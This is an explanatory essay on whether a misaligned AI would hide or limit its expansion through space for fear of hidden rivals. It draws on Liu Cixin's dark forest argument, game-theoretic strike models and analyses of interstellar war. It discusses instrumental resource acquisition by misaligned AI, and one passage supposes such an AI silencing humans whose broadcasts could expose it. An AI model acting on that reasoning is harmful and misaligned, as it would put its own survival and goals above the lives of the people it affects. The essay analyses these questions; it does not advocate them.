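# Would an AI Avoid Visible Expansion for Fear of Hidden Rivals?

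## The dark forest argument and why it is applied to AI

According to the dark forest argument, any civilization that others can detect risks destruction by rivals it has never observed, so a prudent civilization hides. The name comes from a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, and people have mostly used the argument to explain why astronomers find no sign of aliens. It also bears on artificial intelligence, because many researchers expect that a sufficiently capable AI would try to acquire resources far beyond Earth, whatever its makers built it to do. If the argument holds, fear of being detected might stop such an AI from spreading visibly across the galaxy.

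### The silent sky and the visibility objection

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory, "Where are they?", meaning aliens. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent absence of aliens and the plausible expectation, as stated in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), that we should see evidence of other civilizations if they exist and have even modest abilities to travel, communicate or alter their surroundings.

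The expectation rests largely on travel times. In 1975, Michael Hart calculated that probes moving at a tenth of light speed could cover the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years (Centauri Dreams, *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem*, 2026). Frank Tipler then added machines that copy themselves, so that a single launch could start the whole wave. In *Xenology*, the astronomer and novelist David Brin cites a slower estimate by Eric Jones of Los Alamos, in which a sphere of settled systems takes sixty million years to fill the galaxy. Even that is well under one percent of the galaxy's age, which is more than ten billion years. The astronomer David Kipping has extended the reasoning to other galaxies. In his model, with probes at a tenth of light speed, only one galaxy in 240,000 would need to start such a wave for half the universe to be full by now.

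Something seems to stop nearly all dead matter from giving rise to a civilization that visibly spreads through space. The economist Robin Hanson named this obstacle the Great Filter in the 1990s. It may lie far in our past, if the first living cell was a freak event, or ahead of us, in which case technological civilizations arise fairly often and then fail.

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could be a filter that lies ahead if civilizations everywhere build machines they cannot control and die of it. The visibility objection is that misaligned AI cannot explain the silent sky, because such AIs would themselves spread and be seen. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom after him, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources. An AI that aims to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and one that aims to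 guard a building can guard it better with more sensors, spare parts and factories. Both need matter and energy, and nearly all the matter and energy in the galaxy lies around other stars. An AI that killed its makers would therefore spread, and distant astronomers could see its works as easily as those of its makers.

The objection takes for granted that the AI has no reason to care who is watching. The dark forest argument supplies one.

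### Liu's axioms

In the novel *The Dark Forest*, an astrophysicist named Ye Wenjie urges a younger scholar, Luo Ji, to found a discipline she calls cosmic sociology. She asks him to suppose that there are about as many civilizations as observable stars, and gives him two axioms. The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization." The second is that civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XVI* concludes that, because matter is limited, this growth eventually brings civilizations into conflict.

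The two axioms alone do not imply a war of all against all. *Dark Forest Theory*, an essay that rebuilds the novel's reasoning in game theory, points out that two civilizations could accept both axioms and still live in peace if each could verify the other's intentions, or if someone could enforce a treaty between them. Ye therefore gives Luo two further ideas, and the argument depends mostly on these.

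She calls one of them the chain of suspicion. If civilization A discovers civilization B, A cannot tell whether B is peaceful. Even if both are peaceful, A does not know what B thinks of A, and a peaceful B that feared A might attack in self-defence. B can work this out, which gives B a new reason to worry about A, and the same reasoning then applies to A. On Earth, people cut such chains short by talking. Between stars fifty light-years apart, a question and its answer take a century, and a hostile civilization would send the same friendly answer as a harmless one. The game theory on whether the chain would drive two peaceful parties to violence is more qualified than the novel.

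The other idea is the technological explosion, in which a civilization's abilities can leap upward in less time than an exchange of messages takes. A strong civilization that finds a weak one therefore cannot safely ignore it and has a reason to attack early, since the weak one may be stronger by the next time anyone checks. Universe Today uses the same idea to question whether a slow attack would work, because a war fleet carries the technology of the day it left, while its target has decades or centuries to improve.

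Luo concludes from this that when a civilization finds another, the only safe move is to destroy it, and that everyone who understands this keeps quiet. In the image that gives the book its title, every civilization is "an armed hunter stalking through the trees like a ghost." Luo tests the idea by broadcasting the position of a distant star and waiting to see whether anyone destroys the star.

Luo's conclusion contains two rules, one about hiding and one about killing. A civilization could hide without ever attacking anyone. Only the hiding rule matters to an AI deciding whether to expand. The AI would follow that rule only if it believed that killers may be out there, whether or not it is a killer itself.

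Kun, in *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars*, a profile of Chinese science fiction writers, reports that in the early 1990s Liu, then a computer engineer at a power plant, wrote a program that reduced each civilization to a point. At its largest, the program held 350,000 civilizations within a radius of 100,000 light-years, and Liu's 286 computer took hours to work out how they evolved. Kun calls the program's conclusion somewhat naive and does not describe the rules that the points followed. The program helps explain where Liu's picture came from, but it is not evidence for that picture. *The Worst of All Possible Universes* (Liu, 2014), an essay for English-speaking readers, presents the trilogy's setting as one universe among countless possible ones, and a deliberately harsh one. The axioms are stipulated for a novel, so anyone who wants to apply them to real machines has to argue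 for them separately.

### Older versions, and the galaxy that killer probes have emptied

The fear is older than the novel. In the 1960s Fred Saberhagen began publishing stories about the Berserkers, self-reproducing machines that roam the galaxy and destroy life. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) brought the idea into the scientific debate. It surveyed the existing explanations for the absence of aliens, including a scenario Brin called "deadly probes." In this scenario, a single fearful or malevolent civilization builds self-copying machines programmed to seek out and eliminate other life. The machines outlast their makers, fill the galaxy and kill each new civilization soon after it discovers radio. "It need only happen once," Brin wrote, for this to become the galaxy's settled condition. In a variant that Brin credits to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the probes wait for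 new radio traffic and home in on it with bombs.

People often confuse this scenario with the dark forest because both involve something lethal and end in silence. In Liu's galaxy, a great many civilizations are alive and hiding, whereas in Brin's the machines have killed nearly all of them, so the sky would be quiet even if nobody were afraid. Brin's scenario requires one bad actor, once, and machines that keep working for an extremely long time, while Liu's requires a whole population to reason its way to the same policy. Universe Today also questions how a galaxy-wide fleet of killer probes could operate unnoticed, a difficulty that does not apply in the same way to hidden hunters.

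Whether silence protects an AI depends on how the danger finds its targets. Silence helps against hunters who attack whatever they detect, and against Benford's probes, which follow signals. It doesn't help against probes that visit every star in turn, because they would eventually reach an AI that stayed at home. The two pictures can also overlap, with probes destroying most civilizations and fear keeping the survivors quiet. *The 'Great Silence'*, a set of lecture notes on Brin's paper, includes among its reasons why aliens might avoid us that civilizations which know of deadly probes may be careful about leaking radio waves.

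Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski came closer to Liu's reasoning in their novel *The Killing Star*. They assume that any species will put its own survival ahead of another's, and that a species able to reach space is likely to be aggressive. Other species can reason the same way about us, so they will be alarmed by our existence, just as we should be by theirs.

The physicist Adrian Kent reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. MIT Technology Review's *Interstellar Predation Could Explain Fermi Paradox* (2011) reports his proposal that if civilizations compete for scarce resources, evolution may leave only the inconspicuous ones alive. This version needs no chain of suspicion and hardly any reasoning, because selection removes the conspicuous civilizations, and the survivors may never learn why their habits protected them. It is less useful for predicting the behavior of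 a newly built AI, which selection has had no time to shape. Such an AI would have to work out the danger for itself.

Liu's own rule entered the scholarly literature with *The Dark Forest Rule* (Yu, 2015), a three-page paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. Yu likened the rule to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people have no common authority over them and each has cause to fear the rest. The paper ends with a revised rule: use concealment to avoid unknown risks. This version omits the duty to attack, and an AI could follow it without accepting Liu's whole picture of the universe.

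### The argument for an AI

Two terms need fixing first. A hidden rival is a capable civilization or AI that exists within reach but that nobody has observed. A strike is an attack meant to destroy another civilization, launched without waiting for it to attack. With an AI in the place of Liu's civilizations, the argument runs:

1. Hidden rivals may exist.
2. Some of them would strike what they find.
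3. A strike could succeed, in the sense of destroying the AI or most of what it values.
4. Expansion makes it likelier that a rival finds the AI.
5. The AI weighs this danger above what it would gain by expanding.

Therefore the AI has reason not to expand in the open.

The first four premises describe the AI's surroundings and the fifth describes the AI. The case for resource gathering can replace Liu's axiom about growth, and it applies about as well to an AI as to a civilization. His axiom about survival is harder to apply to an AI. Most goals give an AI a reason to stay in existence, because a destroyed AI achieves nothing further, but only as a means to those goals. Such an AI may well gamble with its survival when the prize is large enough, while Liu's civilizations, which put survival first, would not.

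A little arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Let *R* be the probability that a hidden rival exists, *D* the amount by which open expansion raises the chance that this rival finds the AI, *S* the probability that a rival which finds the AI strikes, and *K* the probability that the strike destroys it. The extra risk of destruction that comes with expanding is the product

*R* × *D* × *S* × *K*.

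If the AI goes by average payoffs, it should hold back only when this product, multiplied by what it stands to lose, exceeds what it stands to gain. If, for illustration, *R* and *S* are each one in ten and *D* and *K* are each one half, the extra risk is 1 in 400. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount, and stood to gain the matter of a billion stars, would accept that risk, while one that put survival above everything would refuse it, at least if staying put was safe. The decision therefore depends on the AI's goals as well as the facts about the galaxy, but a near-zero value for any one of the four factors would remove most of the fear whatever those goals were.

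To explain the silent sky, the dark forest argument must apply to almost every civilization. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* makes this point about all explanations of this kind: if 99 percent of civilizations wiped themselves out, the remaining one percent would leave the paradox nearly unchanged. Universe Today raises the same objection to the dark forest, since a single civilization that did not hide would break the silence. But the argument can give one AI a reason to be careful even if there are many exceptions. If only one rival in a hundred would strike, an AI that all hundred can see is still in danger. So a particular AI might be right to hide even if hiding AIs don't explain the silence. A full answer to the visibility objection needs the stronger claim that nearly every AI that could have spread visibly has either hidden or stayed at home.

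The conclusion above is consistent with either of two alternatives to open expansion, which means spreading to other stars without trying to avoid notice from afar. In quiet expansion, the AI still spreads but keeps the signs too faint for distant observers to detect. If it instead stays home, the AI remains in the system where it began and keeps its activity there inconspicuous.

The five premises favour quiet expansion over open expansion, provided that quiet expansion is possible and does not take too many resources. They favour staying home only if the fourth premise is strengthened to say that even careful expansion reveals the AI. Staying home is also hard to reconcile with the third premise, because an AI with everything it owns around one star seems an easier target than an AI spread over thousands. An AI that began on Earth would not start out hidden either. Brin remarks that Earth's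 television broadcasts are already travelling through nearby space and cannot be called back. An AI that took the danger seriously might decide to silence humans, whose transmissions could expose it, before it did anything beyond the solar system, so staying home would not by itself make a misaligned AI any safer for people on Earth.

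## Whether a hidden rival would strike first

An AI has reason to fear being seen only if some of the rivals that might see it would attack. Those rivals could well be AIs themselves. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, reasons that nothing about Earth is likely to be special. If machine intelligence here eventually surpasses its makers and spreads through the galaxy, perhaps after millions of years, the same has probably happened elsewhere, where it may have started hundreds of millions of years earlier. Naudé, an economist, expects such an AI to be a danger to anyone it finds and explains why with two game trees, which are diagrams that show who can move when and what each outcome is worth to each side.

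### When a strike is free and certain

In the first game tree, Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal. An advanced civilization near Proxima Centauri, which Earth knows nothing about, would hear the signal and could reply, stay silent or destroy Earth. Destruction is a loss for Earth and a gain for the aliens, because it prevents any later attack by Earth. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens would therefore destroy Earth if it broadcast, so Earth does best to keep quiet. In the second tree, the aliens choose between striking and doing nothing, and if they do nothing, Earth gets the same choice. Earth would gain by striking, so the aliens strike first. Naudé concludes, quoting an earlier analysis, that "If a civilization can destroy another, it will."

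This result depends entirely on the payoffs. In both trees, a strike always succeeds, does the attacker no harm and goes unseen by others. If striking lowered the aliens' payoff by even slightly more than the danger it averted would, the aliens in the first tree would leave Earth alone. Naudé remarks that a civilization would hesitate to strike in case the attack revealed its position, but neither tree includes this risk. The second tree also lets Earth attack the aliens, although Earth has never noticed them in the accompanying story. If the aliens did nothing, Earth would still not know about them. They might worry that Earth would discover them one day, but that is a weaker reason to attack than the threat of an immediate strike.

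Naudé also allows that AIs may not fear rivals. Evolution made humans wary of strangers, but AIs have a different history. Naudé cites Gale and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that superintelligent AIs may not see one another as threats or resources, and may prefer to cooperate or keep apart.

### What has to be added to the axioms

Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* makes strikes costly and unreliable, and works out what follows. Ou published it in April 2026, revised it in September, and checked the formal claims in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Because Liu's two axioms do not yield the dark forest by themselves, Ou adds five conditions:

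1. No authority can enforce agreements between civilizations.
2. Nobody can verify anyone else's intentions.
3. No message travels faster than light.
4. Technological explosions can happen, as in the novel.
5. When two civilizations have located each other, striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival.

For each condition, Ou gives a case where some part of the dark forest conclusion fails without it. The formal model does not use the axiom about finite matter, though Ou suggests that competition for resources would plausibly make rivals more dangerous.

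Some of the conditions are open to doubt. The second holds if civilizations can only talk, but a peaceful one might prove its intentions by making a sacrifice, such as disarming irreversibly or giving away technology. This works if a peaceful civilization loses no more from the sacrifice than it gains from being trusted, and a hostile one would lose at least as much as it would gain. It is unclear whether anyone could make such a gesture convincingly across light-years.

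The third condition matters because repeated dealings can keep rivals peaceful. If each side answers an attack by attacking in every later round, a patient side does better to hold back. Long delays between rounds weaken this incentive, but only for a side that discounts the future. Suppose that in each round mutual restraint is worth 2 to each side, mutual attack is worth 1, and attacking a side that holds back is worth 3. If rounds are a century apart, Ou's formula implies that restraint is the better choice for any side that discounts the future by less than about 0.7 percent a year. An AI that expected to last for millions of years might easily be that patient. But this reasoning requires the victim to survive the first attack and retaliate, which a first strike is meant to prevent.

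### When striking beats waiting

Take two civilizations that have located each other. Let *q* be the chance that a strike destroys its target, *K* the cost of launching one, and *M* the loss from extinction. (*K* is now a cost. In the product *R* × *D* × *S* × *K* it stood for the chance that a strike succeeds, which is *q* here.)

A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes, which happens with probability *r*, and if the strike works. Its expected loss is *rqM*. A civilization that strikes pays *K* and is safe if its strike works. If the strike fails, which has probability 1 − *q*, the target learns who attacked it and strikes back, again succeeding with probability *q*. The attacker's expected loss is therefore (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Striking is better when this is smaller than *rqM*, and dividing both sides by *qM* gives

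*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

In Naudé's trees *q* is 1 and *K* is 0, so the right-hand side is zero and any fear justifies a strike. With imperfect weapons, a civilization's fear must pass some threshold above zero before it attacks. Greater dread of extinction shrinks the last term, but the threshold never falls below 1 − *q*, because an attacker whose strike fails also risks extinction.

The model favours the attacker in one respect, because the attacker's expected loss does not depend on what the other side was about to do. This is as if a successful strike also cancelled any weapons the victim had already launched. Between stars, those weapons would spend years in flight, and destroying whoever launched them would not stop them.

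Let *p* be the chance that the other side strikes regardless of what it expects. Ou counts both civilizations that are already hostile and those that become a lethal threat before anyone can check on them. If each had a probability of 5 percent, *p* would be just under 10 percent. Including the second kind assumes that a civilization able to destroy another is also willing to. Ou says this assumption is one reading of the technological explosion and does not follow from it.

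If all the peaceful civilizations hold back, the chance of being struck is only *p*, and holding back is the best response as long as *p* is no higher than the threshold. If they all strike, the chance is 1, and striking is the best response as long as the threshold is below 1. Both conditions can hold in the same galaxy, and each pattern is then an equilibrium, meaning that no civilization gains by departing from it alone. Which one prevails depends on what the civilizations expect of each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt that the other will help.

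Suppose that *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.7 and a strike costs almost nothing compared with extinction. The threshold is then 0.3. A civilization's risk of extinction depends as follows on what its peaceful rivals do:

| | They hold back | They are equally likely to do either | They strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| It waits | 7% | 38.5% | 70% |
| It strikes | 21% | 21% | 21% |

Everyone is best off if all the peaceful civilizations hold back, with a risk of 7 percent each. But a civilization with no idea what its peaceful rivals will do is safer striking. This makes striking risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better reply when the other side is equally likely to strike or hold back. If a peaceful rival has those even odds, and the probability that the rival is not peaceful is *p*, the total chance of being struck is (1 + *p*)/2. Striking is safer when this chance exceeds 1 − *q*, where *q* is the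 probability that a strike works. Striking is therefore risk-dominant when *q* exceeds (1 − *p*)/2, which is 0.45 in the example. If strikes worked less often than that, waiting would be safer. If they worked more than 90 percent of the time, 1 − *q* would fall below *p* and mutual restraint would no longer be an equilibrium.

The game theorists Carlsson and van Damme gave a reason for using an even chance in 1993. Suppose each side's estimate of *q* is slightly inaccurate. A civilization whose estimate is exactly at the point where it would switch from waiting to striking cannot tell whether the other side's estimate is higher or lower, so it assumes an even chance that a peaceful rival will strike. The switching point must then be where waiting and striking are equally good given that even chance, which is the boundary of risk dominance. Ou proved in Lean that this holds for the game described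 here, under several assumptions about what the two sides believe beforehand.

So two equals who have found each other, and whose weapons usually work, do have a reason to shoot. Whether *q* is anywhere near 0.7 for an AI spread over many stars depends on physics. *p* is harder to estimate. Only one civilization is known, so there is no evidence for any particular value, and Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true. *p* matters a good deal to the AI because *S*, the chance that a rival which finds it will strike, is at least *p*.

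### Where the chain of suspicion stops

The novel's chain of suspicion seems to raise the danger towards certainty, however small *p* is. Suppose a peaceful civilization's chance of striking out of fear equals its own estimate of the chance that it will be struck. If *p* is 0.1, the estimated danger is 0.19 after one round of this reasoning, 0.27 after two and 0.89 after twenty, and it keeps rising towards 1.

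Ou's essay originally claimed that any positive *p* leads to certainty in this way. Ou withdrew the claim in the September revision, because the assumption about how fear turns into attacks had produced the result. Nothing in the axioms or the five conditions says that civilizations strike in proportion to their fear. By the formula above, a peaceful civilization strikes only if the danger exceeds its threshold. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of peaceful civilizations that would strike if they put the danger at *r*. One round of suspicion then turns an estimate of *r* into

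*p* + (1 − *p*) × *F*(*r*).

If *p* is 0.1 and everyone's threshold is 0.3, no peaceful civilization strikes, so *F* is zero and the danger stays at 0.1 in every round. If everyone's threshold is instead 0.05, all the peaceful civilizations strike in the first round and the danger rises to 1.

Where civilizations differ, a nervous minority can decide the outcome. If one peaceful civilization in five would strike at a danger of 0.1, and the others only above 0.3, the first round would raise the danger to 0.28 and the escalation would stop. If the nervous ones were one in four, the first round would raise it to 0.325, and the rest would strike too. Suspicion can therefore escalate until everyone strikes, but two peaceful civilizations that cannot know each other's intentions will not necessarily fight.

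### What happens when strategies compete

Civilizations might also settle on a policy without reasoning their way to it, if the ones with bad policies die out. Ou tested this with a simulation of 100 civilizations placed at random on a flat map whose opposite edges join. Each inherits two traits: whether it broadcasts, and whether it strikes whatever it finds. A share *p* is hostile and strikes regardless of the second trait. A civilization can find another only after the other's light has had time to reach it, and broadcasters are much easier to find than hiders. Strikes travel at light speed and succeed with probability *q*. If a strike fails, the target strikes back, and any strike may also reveal the attacker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, a survivor's offspring replaces it, and survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be the parent. Traits occasionally mutate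 at birth.

Ou ran each setting twelve times, for 3,000 steps a run. With *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.7, silence spread in every run, as the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less. The share that struck also fell, to 2 percent or less in every run, even though striking is risk-dominant at these values.

The two-player game begins with two civilizations that have located each other, so each has a reason to fear an attack at any moment. In the simulation, two civilizations seldom find each other. A civilization that strikes whatever it finds mostly kills others that had not noticed it, and it loses more through failed strikes and exposure than it gains by occasionally removing a real threat. An AI with a hidden rival is in much the same position as those unaware civilizations. It has not found the rival, so the rival has no reason to fear an imminent attack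 from it.

Striking survived only under extreme conditions, in which 30 percent of civilizations were hostile, strikes worked 95 percent of the time, and bystanders never saw them. Under these conditions, strikers made up between 15 and 85 percent of the non-hostile civilizations in eleven of the twelve runs, and a majority in four. In four longer runs without mutation, every civilization ended up striking in one run and none did in the other three, which fits a game with two equilibria. When Ou removed the hostile civilizations and made contact rewarding enough, most civilizations kept broadcasting.

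These results come from a simplified model in which the number of civilizations never changes, newcomers copy the survivors, and no civilization grows stronger than another. The last assumption matters because in another simulation, where civilizations grow and learn, the strong often strike the weak.

### Witnesses and retaliation

A hidden rival may have hidden rivals of its own, but most analyses of whether to strike first leave them out. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen such analyses from work on aliens and on human conflict and found that ten assume everyone knows exactly who the players are.

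One of the ten, *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018), starts from the problem of language. On the most influential philosophical account, words get their meaning from how speakers use them in context, so learning an unknown language requires trying phrases and seeing what happens. Between stars this is impossible on any useful timescale, and two civilizations could exchange signals for centuries without ever understanding each other. Because they cannot reassure each other, they fall into what political theorists call a Hobbesian trap, in which fear pushes each side towards the risk-dominant choice and possibly towards mutual destruction. The paper illustrates the trap with a Cold War game between the United States and the Soviet Union. Even so, as Dam notes, the paper says it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to strike first. It argues that knowing where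 an alien civilization lives is itself dangerous, and that nobody should spread such knowledge.

The philosopher Steven Firth objects that the trap catches only risk-averse players. *Place Your Bets* (2023), a summary of Firth's paper, argues that any civilization we meet will have evolved in the same physical universe and must have learned to cooperate to build its technology, so both sides can expect to gain a great deal from contact. But a species whose members cooperate with one another may still treat strangers very badly, as humans often have. Ou's formula leaves out the gains from contact because they are tiny compared with *M*, though an AI that cared about survival only as a means to something else might give them more weight.

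Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, offer another way out of the trap. They argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. If so, something presumably stops them from attacking each other, and two newly acquainted civilizations that both reasoned this way would each have less reason to attack. Whether an AI can safely be seen depends on what that something is, which the argument does not establish. Visibility is safe if civilizations survive because they hold back, but not if they survive because they hide. A neighbour that was easy to see and still alive would be evidence that they hold back. The argument also depends on having found another civilization, which an AI whose rivals are all hidden has not done.

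Fear of retaliation could stop a hidden rival from striking first. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, compares a strike between stars with the preventive nuclear war that some American planners wanted in the early Cold War. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to be a serious threat. The reasoning was much like Liu's, that a war that might happen would happen sooner or later, and a later one would be worse. The plan was rejected partly because some Soviet bombs would have reached their targets despite any American attack, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

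To escape punishment, an interstellar attacker must find its targets, hit them and destroy them, and no other civilization, including any it has not detected, must respond. Even if it is 95 percent sure of each of these four things, it has a 19 percent chance of being punished. The victim would not need to keep weapons on alert, since it can spend decades preparing a reply that takes centuries to arrive. A civilization too powerful to fear retaliation would gain little by killing a weaker one. Korhonen adds that ancient, hostile civilizations, if they existed, would have had time to post automated sentinels at most stars, and would have been foolish to let anyone develop technology before attacking.

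The essay *Colder Wars* argues the opposite, that mutual assured destruction will not work in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly guaranteed. Korhonen concedes that one side may be too far ahead for the other to hurt it, since half of the galaxy's rocky planets are probably at least 1.8 billion years older than Earth. Korhonen answers that the more advanced civilization has no need to strike, but this holds only if it expects to stay ahead, and the technological explosion gives it a reason to doubt that.

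In Korhonen's account, the most worrying rivals are civilizations that can send craft between stars but have never settled beyond their own system. A single attack could destroy them, so they have the most to fear from any neighbour. If civilizations stay home because of the dark forest argument, they therefore remain in the position where a first strike is most tempting. A neighbour's ability to travel between stars would alarm them, because any fast interstellar craft is also a weapon. Radio messages worry Korhonen less, since a suspicious listener has to consider that a message may be bait, meant to lure hostile civilizations into revealing themselves. If an AI expanded openly, its probes would therefore look more threatening than any broadcast.

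Third parties can also take sides before an attack. Ou proves that each ally who would avenge the victim makes a strike less attractive, and that with enough such allies, waiting is better than striking whatever the other side does. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) goes much further and predicts a galaxy dominated by benevolent civilizations, joined in a cooperative network whose collective defence would hold off occasional attacks by young ones. Such a network would deter attacks, but to form it, civilizations would first have to reveal themselves to each other and establish trust, which the five conditions make difficult.

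### When nobody can know that they have found everyone

A hidden bystander can deter an attacker if the attacker takes seriously the possibility that one exists. Dam works out how seriously the attacker must take that possibility before the case for striking becomes unreliable. In Dam's model, an agent has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive as long as possible and can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby.

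Suppose that, if nobody unseen interferes, one course gives the agent *m* more steps of expected survival than another. Let *n* be the number of steps after the first, and *a* the chance that the agent gets through a quiet step alive. Unseen agents might reverse the ranking. At worst, they kill the agent soon after it takes the course that looked better, whereas they would have protected it through every remaining step had it taken the other. The reversal is always smaller than *a*(*n* − 1) steps, though it can come as close to that as one likes. If the agent gives probability *w* to unseen agents acting, the course that looked better is therefore still ahead by more than

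(1 − *w*)*m* − *wa*(*n* − 1),

and this is zero or more as long as *w* is no higher than

*m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Up to that probability, the course that looks better when the agent ignores unseen agents remains better, whatever it believes about them. Above that probability, at least one possible belief about them would make the other course better.

Dam applies the formula to a case that strongly favours striking. The neighbour is certain to attack in every later step, with a 99 percent chance of killing the agent each time. A first strike has a 90 percent chance of removing the neighbour, and the agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving a quiet step. Over two later steps, striking gives the agent 2.63 expected steps of survival and doing neither gives 1.91. The margin *m* is 0.722 and *a*(*n* − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 44.5 percent. Even against a known aggressor, the case for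 striking is secure only if the agent puts the chance of outside interference at or below that threshold, which drops to 39.8 percent over six later steps and 3.9 percent over two hundred.

That steep fall depends on the possibility of help. An agent with a one-in-ten risk of dying in each quiet step can't expect to last long whatever it does, so the margin *m* soon stops growing. A powerful protector could keep it alive almost indefinitely, so the possible gain from an unseen agent grows with every step. When Dam rules out help, the limit barely changes, from 47.1 percent over two steps to 47.4 percent over two hundred. The limit over six steps also rises from 39.8 to 76.8 percent if every unseen agent is too far away to respond for the first five, but an agent can't be sure that none is closer.

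None of this proves that striking is a mistake. The same limit applies to the cases for restraint and collaboration, and Dam writes that the results "recommend no course." A rival whose estimate of outside interference is above the limit might still be right to strike, depending on what it thinks the unseen agents would do. Dam describes a case in which striking a harmless neighbour prolongs the attacker's life. The strike draws a weak enemy, which makes a strong enemy less likely to find the attacker alive, so the strong enemy uses its one attack elsewhere. In Dam's numbers, the agent can expect to last 4.87 steps out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

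The limit also applies only to agents that want to survive. Dam's model includes hostile agents, which value the destruction they cause and care about surviving only because it lets them cause more. The threat of retaliation deters such an agent less, because being destroyed would deprive it only of future attacks.

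## Whether a strike could destroy an AI spread over many stars

A rival that wants to strike is dangerous only if it can destroy the AI, or at least most of what the AI values, and that depends heavily on how many star systems the AI occupies. Suppose a strike on one system works 70 percent of the time. An AI that stays home then has a 30 percent chance of surviving. If it holds ten systems, any one of which could rebuild the rest, and each strike succeeds or fails independently, the attacker has less than a 3 percent chance of destroying all ten. Weapons that work 99 percent of the time would destroy all 100 systems of a larger AI a little over a third of the time, but would destroy all 1,000 systems of a still larger one only about once in 23,000 attempts.

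Strikes on different star systems may not succeed or fail independently. Copies of one AI might share a flaw in their software or defences, and an attacker who found it could exploit it everywhere. The attacker would still have to reach every star system, and most of the disagreement about war in space is about how hard that is.

### War between galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that war between civilizations that each fill a galaxy would favour the defender. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, set out the argument in a talk recorded in March 2026. In the scenario, two equally matched civilizations occupy neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. Both have invented everything useful, and neither can get round the known laws of physics. Both can use the energy of all their stars through Dyson swarms, which are masses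 of collectors that surround a star, capture much of its light and give off the energy as heat. The attacker has three kinds of weapon: lasers, invasion fleets and relativistic projectiles, which are objects sent at a large fraction of light speed to destroy targets by impact.

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the victim is the weapon. Wiblin supposes that swarms across the attacker's galaxy deliver 10<sup>35</sup> watts to a single planet, roughly the output of 260 million Suns, and says that this would destroy Earth in a few microseconds. It would actually take about two milliseconds, because pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules.

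The size of the laser is a bigger problem. A beam widens as it travels, and after a distance *L* its radius is about

*r* = 1.22 *λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *D* the width of the array that emits it. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics critique of Millidge's essay, takes the essay to assume arrays about 1,000 kilometres wide. With visible light, an array of that size would produce a spot 14 million kilometres in radius at the distance of the neighbouring galaxy. A spot 300 kilometres in radius needs an array about 0.3 astronomical units wide, or nearly a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique itself asks for 100 to 1,000 astronomical units, which is hundreds or thousands of times too much by the same formula. An array of 0.3 units would fit around a star, and a civilization that can build a Dyson swarm could presumably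 build one.

The critique also objects that nobody could synchronise emitters across a whole galaxy during a battle. That would rule out the strike if all the light had to combine into a single wave. But each star could send its own beam, timed to converge with the others on one planet according to a schedule agreed long in advance.

The laser works, but aiming it is difficult. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and anything fixed around them are predictable enough to hit after such a delay, but habitats that keep changing course at random are not. Millidge therefore advises a defender to take the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of moving habitats, so that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog." This wastes some energy and slows any thinking that depends on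 many computers being close together.

Relativistic projectiles can hit moving habitats because they carry sensors and can steer as they approach. But they travel more slowly than light. At 0.9 times light speed, a projectile from the neighbouring galaxy arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss, without destroying it, by using a laser to blind it and push it slightly sideways. Wiblin considers this the main source of the defender's advantage, since a push takes far fewer resources than a launch.

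The critique questions whether the push would take so little energy. Its example is a million-tonne projectile moving at 0.9 times light speed, which is detected one light-hour away and must be made to miss by 100 kilometres. The critique allows the defender 4,000 seconds and calculates a push of 25 metres per second, which would take about 10<sup>20</sup> joules. But the light that reveals the projectile takes 3,600 of those seconds to arrive, and the laser beam then needs time to travel out. That leaves about 200 seconds, so the push must be about twenty times stronger. Even then, the attacker used about 10<sup>26</sup> joules to launch the projectile, tens of thousands of times what the defender needs to deflect it. The gap would be wider if the defender detected the projectile farther out, and narrower if the projectile broke into thousands of pieces near its target.

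Invasion fleets do worst. They have to slow down as they approach, which means pointing their exhaust for thousands of years at the people they hope to surprise. According to the critique, a ship could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between galaxies, but the sail would glow too. On arrival, the fleet would face an enemy with all its industry at hand.

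Wiblin names two exceptions to the defender's advantage. A young civilization, or one that keeps everything around a few fixed points, could lose nearly everything in a surprise attack. Some attackers might also value destruction for its own sake and not care how much they lost, although such a visible campaign could provoke others to intervene. Otherwise, Wiblin argues, attackers would use up more resources in the war than they could gain by conquest. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would end up with more of them by using its own galaxy than by attacking its neighbours.

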